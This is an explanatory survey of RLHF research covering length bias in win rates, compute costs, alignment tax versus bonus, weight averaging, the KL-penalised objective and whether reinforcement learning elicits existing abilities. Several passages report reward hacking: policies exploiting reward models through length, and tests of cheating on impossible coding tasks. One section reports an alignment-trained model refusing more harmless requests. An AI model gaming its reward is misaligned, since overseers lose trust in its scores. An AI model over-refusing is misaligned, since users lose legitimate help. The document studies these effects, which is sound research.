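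The supervised baseline was at a disadvantage because it learned to imitate whatever summaries Reddit users had written, good or bad, while the RLHF model also benefited from thousands of hours of careful labelling. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their result shows that human feedback was better than imitating the available summaries, but not that an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. InstructGPT's supervised baseline was fairer, because OpenAI had hired people to write its demonstrations.

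More reinforcement learning can't keep substituting for a larger model. When Stiennon and colleagues let policies move further from the supervised model, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. A larger reward model or more labels can help, but only slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

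### How much of a win rate is length?

RLHF tends to make answers longer, and judges may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful material or just because they look more thorough. Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens, partly to reduce this problem, but their RLHF models still wrote longer summaries than the supervised ones. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap in labellers' preference between the two. After adjusting for length, labellers still preferred the RLHF model's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters about 65% of the time.

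Their reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. The team had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how far length alone could go. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had been through SFT and ran reinforcement learning twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward that depended only on length:

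reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for answers to web questions. An answer of exactly that length earns the full reward of 1, regardless of its content, and the reward falls as the answer's length moves away from L in either direction. Both runs kept the KL penalty.

| Training data | Average length before and after ordinary RLHF | Win rate over SFT, ordinary reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
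|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, human labels | 100 → 230 tokens | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, website votes | 203 → 257 tokens | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation, synthetic labels | 59 → 94 tokens | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement, but that doesn't mean the judges simply preferred longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues chose the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the chosen answers won only 48% of the time on web questions, despite averaging 141 tokens. The model trained on the length-only reward won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens. Removing the KL penalty reduced its win rate to 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length by adding description.

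Another of their experiments suggests that much of the extra length was unnecessary. Rescaling the reward during training kept answers to web questions at an average of 128 tokens, a little over half the length of those from ordinary RLHF. The shorter answers won 49% of the time against the longer ones.

These results probably overstate the problem for InstructGPT. The experiments used OpenAI's language models as judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length themselves. The reward model for web questions, the only one of the three trained on human labels, predicted preferences correctly 61.5% of the time, while InstructGPT's was correct 72.4% of the time. A weak reward model is more likely to rely on an easy cue such as length. OpenAI also told its judges that a helpful answer should not be overly long or rambling. Still, the experiments show that a respectable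 win rate over an SFT model can come from a reward that contains no information about quality.

### What a win rate leaves out

Even with length controlled, a win rate measures only which answer people prefer, not how much a model knows. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, so difficult technical questions probably counted for less than they would with expert judges. The labellers also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

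Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT about the purpose of a list in a short computer program. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a clear explanation that wasn't quite correct. Most people would prefer InstructGPT's reply, but that preference is weak evidence of which model understands programs better. When the researchers sampled GPT-3 repeatedly, it answered the question in about half of the samples.

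Labellers can also favour poor answers. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that the result could not be predicted accurately, followed by a list of several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

A win rate also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. A developer who wants a model to write short advertisements can learn a lot from InstructGPT's results, but one who needs contracts translated can't assume that the small model would beat the large one. On several public benchmarks, InstructGPT did worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

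### The cost in compute

OpenAI measured the cost of training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. For the 175-billion-parameter models, the figures were:

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

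Most of the reinforcement-learning compute probably went to ordinary pretraining text rather than to learning from human feedback. For every answer the policy generated, OpenAI mixed in eight examples of this text, or about 2 million in total. If each had the maximum 2,048 tokens, they came to about 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 300 billion GPT-3 was pretrained on. At the same compute per token as pretraining, they would account for about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. Davidson and colleagues' estimate leaves out this text, which would explain why they put all of InstructGPT's fine-tuning at only 0.31% of pretraining compute.

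OpenAI's figures cover single training runs and leave out other costs. The reward model took little compute to train. Even if every prompt had come with nine answers of the maximum length, training it would have taken only about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Trial runs took more compute, because OpenAI tried five learning rates for the largest SFT model alone. The figures also exclude the pay of about 40 contractors and the time researchers spent training and supervising them. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all training runs, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but don't say what fraction.

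Labour was already a large part of the summarisation project's cost. The training set took thousands of labeller hours, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for one day.

A small model saves more compute after training than during it. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 1.3-billion-parameter model needs less than 1% of the compute that a 175-billion-parameter model needs to generate an answer of the same length. Longer answers reduce the saving. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, ordinary RLHF made answers to web questions 2.3 times as long, so each would take at least 2.3 times as much compute to generate.

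The 2022 percentages are a poor guide to how much of a model's training is now post-training. For the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, post-training took about 16% of the total training time, even without classic RLHF.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues compare improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts and RLHF, by their compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and an improvement raises its score to p*. If reaching p* without the improvement would take training compute C′, the gain is C′/C.

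One example uses human feedback on mathematics, although it isn't RLHF. People marked each step of a model's solutions as right or wrong, and a second model learned from these marks to choose the best of many solutions. This raised the score by about 8 percentage points over a similar method that checked only final answers. When both used the final-answer method, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute of another scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times as much pretraining compute (200^(8/20)).

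Davidson and colleagues used OpenAI's published results to estimate that SFT and reinforcement learning together gave InstructGPT a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions. They consider this figure overly optimistic because it is based on human preference, which is what the reinforcement learning optimised.

The 3,900-fold figure is also partly an extrapolation. It comes from multiplying the 30-fold gain from SFT by the 130-fold gain from reinforcement learning. Taken literally, it implies that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT would match a prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, but the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. The definition also requires models that make the best use of their compute, whereas GPT-3 models of every size were trained on 300 billion tokens.

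Among public benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 130 on two summarisation tests and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They found no gain on many others.

Even the three large gains are hard to interpret, because a gain can also look large when extra pretraining compute barely raises the score. On the news-summary test, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, GPT-3 scored 0.182 with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.197 with 6 billion and 0.196 with 175 billion. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat all three with 0.214, but GPT-3 improved so little with size that nobody can say how much pretraining compute would have produced the same score. On TruthfulQA, with a standard question-and-answer prompt, the smallest of these GPT-3 models already gave truthful answers more often than the largest before any human feedback,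 31% of the time compared with 28%.

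## Does RLHF raise or lower scores on capability tests?

RLHF has raised scores in some cases and lowered them in others. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that it lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests, while Anthropic found that it raised the scores of its larger models. A loss of performance on other tasks because of alignment training is called an alignment tax, and a gain is called an alignment bonus. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a tax matters for safety because it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

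### The losses in InstructGPT

OpenAI's researchers also tested their models on public datasets. In SQuAD 2.0, a model answers questions about a short passage and has to recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. DROP questions need some reasoning, such as working out which of five age groups in a town was the second largest. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a paragraph, and in RTE it decides whether a statement follows from a passage. The 175-billion-parameter models got these scores, out of 100, with no worked examples in the prompt:

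| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Most of the losses on SQuAD and translation came from reinforcement learning, but about 12 of the 14 points lost on DROP came from SFT. This split between the two stages is approximate, because OpenAI started reinforcement learning from supervised models whose training included 10% pretraining text. However, RLHF raised the RTE score by 14 points.

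With worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model no longer scored below GPT-3 on DROP (35.9 against 35.3). It could therefore still do the task, and without examples it had probably been giving answers in the wrong form. Examples helped the model trained with RLHF alone much less. It scored 27.8 on DROP and 52.0 on SQuAD, compared with 35.3 and 69.8 for GPT-3.

Some of the remaining loss may come from how these tests measure success. SQuAD and DROP use an F1 score, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44". Ignoring "the", three of the answer's nine words match, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. The answer is correct but loses half the marks because it is a full sentence, which people may well prefer.

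### Mixing in pretraining text

OpenAI reduced the tax with the pretraining text that it mixed into reinforcement learning, which added a term to the quantity the policy maximises:

(reward − KL penalty) + γ × (average of log π(z) over pretraining texts z)

Here π(z) is the probability the policy gives to a text z, and γ sets the weight given to predicting that text. Ouyang and colleagues used γ = 27.8 for all three model sizes. With worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and beat it on HellaSwag, but still trailed it by 2 points on DROP and 3 on translation. Without worked examples, the DROP loss hardly changed. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

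A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised the penalty's weight β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, but this never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores and sharply reduced the reward. A plausible explanation is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to training prompts. A policy can stay close to the original model on requests for stories and advertisements while its predictions on French news or encyclopedia passages change a great deal. The pretraining term acts directly on such passages.

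Mixing pretraining text into RLHF training lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model gave answers that were both true and informative 75% of the time without pretraining text and 69% with it. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 52% to 29%. GPT-3 scored 25% at the larger size and 19% at the smaller, so the pretraining text preserved some of GPT-3's weaknesses as well as its abilities.

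The amount of reinforcement learning also affected scores. In three runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model that used pretraining text and lasted twice as long as usual, the SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

### The gains at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues started from models trained to imitate how they behaved when given a prompt describing a helpful assistant, without SFT on human-written answers. They mixed no pretraining text into reinforcement learning. They averaged scores over seven tests: HellaSwag, MMLU (exam-style questions across many subjects), three sets of science questions, a trivia test, and a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

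RLHF lowered the average test score for small models. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised the average when the prompt contained no worked examples and left it unchanged when the prompt contained some. Trivia was the only test on which these larger models did not improve. This pattern suggests that RLHF and worked examples help in a similar way, by making clear what kind of answer the task needs. It is therefore unclear whether RLHF adds any ability.

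Anthropic also tested how RLHF on ordinary conversations affected the coding ability of models already trained on Python code from GitHub. The feedback contained hardly any code, because crowdworkers had not been asked to test coding and most of them probably knew little about it. RLHF still raised the larger models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, but lowered the smaller models' scores. The comparison omits the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable.

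RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which can distort a comparison at any single sampling setting. Bai's team therefore tried ten combinations of settings for each 52-billion-parameter model and compared the best results. The RLHF model still scored modestly higher. The original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF model did no better than the original.

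### Why the two results differ

Bai and colleagues emphasise model size. They cite earlier evidence that larger models learn more effectively from fine-tuning and forget less, and they warn that experiments on small models can mislead researchers about large ones. One of their own experiments fits this: making harmlessness data count ten times as much in training a reward model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but only 1.5% at 52 billion. They also offer a narrower explanation for the small models' losses. Crowdworkers had mostly compared answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited models of that size best.

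In OpenAI's results, by contrast, larger models lost more. RLHF without pretraining text lowered SQuAD scores by 6.6 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 11.2 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 20.6 for the 175-billion-parameter model. The DROP losses also grew with size, from 3.0 to 7.6 to 14.5. The larger models started with higher scores and so had more points to lose, but they also lost a larger proportion of their scores.

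Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Three of OpenAI's four main losses were on tasks where the model writes an answer and a program compares its wording with a reference. Anthropic used mostly multiple-choice questions and listed the options in the prompt. Its researchers found that this format tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which could exaggerate the difference between sizes. They also expected RLHF models to do badly on rigidly formatted tests, because the model may have become unlikely to give any of the acceptable answers.

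HellaSwag is the only one of these capability tests that both teams used. RLHF without pretraining text lowered the score of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model by 4 points, while Anthropic reports an improvement for its 52-billion-parameter model. OpenAI counted the continuation with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer, and this method depends on the kind of text prediction that preference training disturbs. But the teams also used different training prompts, reward models and starting points, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results.

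### GPT-4's exams and its calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of a set of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability. It left out free-response questions because how it collected those answers would have favoured a model that follows instructions.

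That result agrees with Anthropic's finding that RLHF barely changes scores when the prompt contains worked examples, as OpenAI's exam prompts did. But an average can hide gains and losses on individual exams, and multiple-choice sections are weak evidence of how RLHF affects translation or long answers.

RLHF made GPT-4 much worse calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. On a subset of MMLU questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards. Exam scores don't measure this change because they count only whether the chosen option is correct.

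The RLHF objective makes this loss of calibration likely. In pretraining, if the next word is "yes" in 70% of similar cases, a model minimises its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. RLHF instead shifts probability towards answers that the reward model scores higher. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with 70% on answer A and 30% on answer B, and the reward model scores A just 0.05 higher. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds on A rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, and its probability becomes 97%. The model still favours A, but its confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

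### Averaging the weights

A developer who keeps the model from before RLHF can also reduce the tax after training is over. Yong Lin, Hangyu Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first confirmed that RLHF imposed a clear tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They then took a weighted average of the model's parameters before and after RLHF:

θ = α θ_after + (1 − α) θ_before

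Setting α to 1 gives the RLHF model and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Values in between trade preference scores against performance on the old tasks. This simple average gave a better trade-off than a wide range of other methods for preventing forgetting. Averaging different layers of the network in different proportions improved the trade-off further, and the researchers extended the results to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

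This work shows that a developer can recover much of the lost performance without collecting new labels or repeating the reinforcement learning. It also shows that ordinary RLHF still lowered the performance of small models in 2023. Averaging reduces that loss but doesn't produce a net gain, because it usually gives up some of the improvement in preference.

### Prompts and rewards in a 2026 recipe

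*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active per token. The training had eight stages, beginning with SFT and ending with RLHF. The team tested the model after each stage, so RLHF's separate effect is easier to see than in a comparison between a base model and a finished product.

The team used an openly available 8-billion-parameter reward model and collected no new human labels. They considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts, including HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released from its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants. Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The team then removed examples whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise defective, which cut the dataset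 from 112,052 to 75,815 examples.

Prompts from a second dataset, HelpSteer3, covered more varied and complex tasks, but when the model was trained on them, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang's team attribute this to the reward model, which could not reliably score answers to those prompts. They rejected prompts with complicated constraints or tool use for the same reason.

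The final run used the filtered HH-RLHF prompts and a penalty for overlong answers. It produced these changes:

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts (win rate) | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing (win rate) | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench, instruction following | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 90.0 | 90.0 |

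A language model judged the Arena-Hard answers by comparing them with those of an older version of GPT-4, so those two rows measure preference rather than ability. The other three rows show neither a loss nor a gain in capability. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the drop on the 2024 exam is smaller than one problem.

Results on web-search tasks were also mostly stable. BrowseComp went from 37.2 to 37.1 and HLE-Verified stayed at 51.1, but Seal-0, a test with conflicting or unhelpful search results, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. RLHF was the only training stage between these measurements, so it may have caused the drop, but a difference of that size could also be noise. An earlier RLVR stage raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5, and another raised a coding score from 68.6 to 75.9. In this recipe, the gains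 on mathematics, science and coding tests came from SFT and RLVR, while RLHF mainly changed how often the judge preferred the model's answers.

*Rufus-Air* gives no scores for the failed runs, so the size of the damage is unknown. It is also unclear why the filter helped, because it removed examples based on their recorded answers, while reinforcement learning used only the prompts. Broken answers may tend to accompany broken conversations, or another change between the runs may have made the difference. The team acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full controlled comparisons.

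Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than one based on checking answers, and a late stage exposes the model to the learned reward for less time. They note that this order does not protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters. To guard against a loss of capability, they chose prompts that the reward model could judge and kept testing the abilities they wanted to preserve.

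### Replacing 5% of the training data

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that tested alignment training inside a modern reinforcement-learning run. The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. They trained one on the standard mixture of reinforcement-learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with conversations designed to reward behaviour such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction.

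This training differs from RLHF in its rewards. A language model wrote the conversations from descriptions of 15 traits and 12 subject areas, and each conversation came with written criteria for a good response. A conversation might require the model being trained to correct an unsupported medical claim or plan a risky update to a machine's software. The paper describes no human preference labels for this data. The results are therefore evidence about whether alignment training in general lowers capability, but only indirect evidence about human feedback.

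The model with the alignment data scored higher on all four capability tests:

| Test | Standard data | With 5% alignment data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT, mathematics | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

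The gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are larger than the uncertainty from sampling the models' answers. But two training runs of the same recipe can end with different scores, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much they vary. It is therefore unclear how much of the 7-point gain on software engineering came from the alignment data. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of lost capability, which is the safer conclusion.

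The effect on alignment was broader. The model with the alignment data did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, reward hacking (collecting reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring), safety, health advice and similar matters. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 losses were statistically significant. A third model, whose alignment data covered only health, also did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including one that checks whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks.

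In another control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. Scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative alignment and health tests, whereas seven of the ten improved significantly with the original rewards. The comparison didn't cover GPQA or SWE-Bench Pro, so the higher capability scores could have come from the rewards or just from the change of data.

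The model with the alignment data was better aligned, but it also refused more often. It refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the model with standard data, and in 2.7% of ordinary conversations, compared with 1.5%. The extra refusals do not explain most of the improvement in alignment, because the model with the alignment data still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at questions that both models answered. However, GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro do not measure the loss to users whose harmless requests are refused.

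The aligned behaviour was also harder to undo. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice lowered the average score on five health tests by 25 points for the standard model and 12 for the alignment-trained model. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also affected the alignment-trained model less than it affected an earlier model. But the earlier model had not been through this reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the alignment data.

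### What decides between a tax and a bonus

The evidence suggests that whether RLHF lowers test scores depends on whether training protects the model's earlier abilities. When OpenAI gave pretraining text more weight and kept the rest of the procedure fixed, the losses on SQuAD and DROP shrank. Averaging model weights also recovered performance on a small model. Neither method guarantees that scores will rise above their level before RLHF, and both can undo some of what RLHF achieved.

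Larger models fared better after RLHF in Anthropic's experiments, but among OpenAI's three model sizes, the 175-billion-parameter model's scores fell the most on SQuAD and DROP. Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gained less on reasoning tests from a fixed reward model, which is another reason not to expect the gains from RLHF to keep growing with size. A large model is probably better able to avoid a drop in scores, provided that the rest of the training is suitable.

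Prompts and reward models have to suit each other. *Rufus-Air* shows this most clearly. With the same reward model, training on one set of prompts improved preference and changed little else, while training on another set damaged reasoning. The missing figures make this weaker evidence than OpenAI's. A reward model that can't tell a good scientific answer from a bad one will reinforce something else, such as style or length, and may make the model worse at science.

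Whether RLHF appears to raise or lower capability can depend on how the test is given and scored. A base model may do badly on a question given without examples because it hasn't been shown what form the answer should take, and RLHF can then look like a large gain in ability. On a test that requires a short phrase, the same training can look like a loss. The fairest comparison gives both models worked examples and accepts correct answers however they are worded. The GPT-4 exam comparison comes close to this, and the two models scored almost the same.

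## Does RLHF add abilities or bring out existing ones?

RLHF probably works mostly by bringing out abilities the base model already has (elicitation), but few experiments have tested this with human preferences. Most of the dispute since 2025 is about RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. RLHF and RLVR can use the same KL-penalised objective, and its solution explains why many researchers expect both to work by elicitation.

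### The solution of the KL-penalised objective

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities of answer y before and after training, and r(y) its reward. Summing over every possible answer, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

while still adding up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives the derivation in full. It adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

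r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = r(y)/β + (λ − β)/β

The last term is the same for every answer, so after taking exponentials it becomes a constant, 1/Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β )

The objective is strictly concave, so this reweighting of the starting policy is its only maximum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares the reweighting to updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

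Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly 5% of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.25. Right answers gain a factor of e⁴, or about 54.6, and wrong ones a factor of 1. The new chance of a right answer is

(0.05 × 54.6) / (0.05 × 54.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.74

The base model, which is right 5% of the time, needs about 27 tries to have the same 75% chance of getting at least one right answer, since 1 − 0.95²⁷ is about 0.75. Training has made the model far more reliable without giving it any answer it could not already produce. An answer that starts with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. Very rare answers also stay rare at this β. A right answer that starts at one in a million rises only to about one in 18,000.

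A smaller β allows much larger changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those to which the starting model gives a probability above zero. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which would make the one-in-a-million answer almost certain. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so the formula by itself rules out very little. The practical limit is whether training ever finds the rare answer.

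### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training covers every possible answer. PPO only approximates this, because it learns from the answers the policy generates. InstructGPT generated about eight answers per training prompt. In eight tries, a one-in-a-million answer has about a 1 in 125,000 chance of appearing at least once, and the reward can't directly reinforce an answer that never appears.

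The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can improve or worsen its answers to another. If the formula held exactly and the reward were correctness, training would raise the chance of success on every problem the base model sometimes solved, and pass@k would never fall. A fall in pass@k is therefore a sign that at least one of these conditions does not hold.

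Developers also change the penalty during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they often adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Some reset the reference model, replacing π₀ with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, k rounds of this have the same effect as dividing β by k. In the example above, two rounds would raise the chance of a right answer from 5% to 99.4%. In the paper's RLHF experiments, resets led to significantly better results by the true standard than a lower β did, which the formula does not explain.

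### Evidence from chat models in 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis": a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 example answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples mainly from online question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and wrote most of the rest themselves.

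Human judges compared LIMA with commercial models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. This is good evidence that a capable base model needs few examples to become a useful assistant, but weaker evidence about what RLHF does, because LIMA had no RLHF and the other models started from different base models.

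A win rate can also miss differences in ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-specific models did far better on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. Learning an assistant's style was not enough to bring out everything the base model could do, although the task-specific training may also have only brought out abilities the base model already had.

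*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing RLHF, because it studied Llama-2-chat, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that changed most were often words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while most of the factual content came from tokens the base model also favoured.

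Lin and colleagues then left the base models untrained and gave them a prompt with general instructions and three examples in a polished assistant style. On a test of 1,000 instructions, this method matched or beat Llama-2-70b-chat. But their token comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT, and two models trained only with SFT showed a similarly small share of changed tokens. The base model also saw the chat model's earlier words at every position, so an early change could have led it to agree with the chat model's later words.

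### How much a few tokens can change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a small share of tokens can make. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version trained with RLVR on checked mathematics answers. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The researchers then ran both models together. They used the RLVR model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it. Later choices mattered more, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit.

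The base model could evidently write most of a correct solution, which supports the elicitation view, but the trained model still had to supply the important 4%. So the small share of changed tokens in Llama-2-chat doesn't mean that training had a small effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. It improved results on MATH-500, an easier test, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The AIME result doesn't rule out elicitation, because power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities, while reinforcement learning also uses a reward that can favour correct answers with a low probability.

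### Pass@k before and after RLVR

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the earlier models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages:

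| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A different RLVR-trained version of it solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The base model gave sound reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 problems.

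The losses at pass@256 were small compared with the gains at pass@1. Of the six RLVR algorithms the team compared, one finished slightly above the base model on all three problem sets. The evidence that RLVR added little at large k is therefore stronger than the evidence that it took much away.

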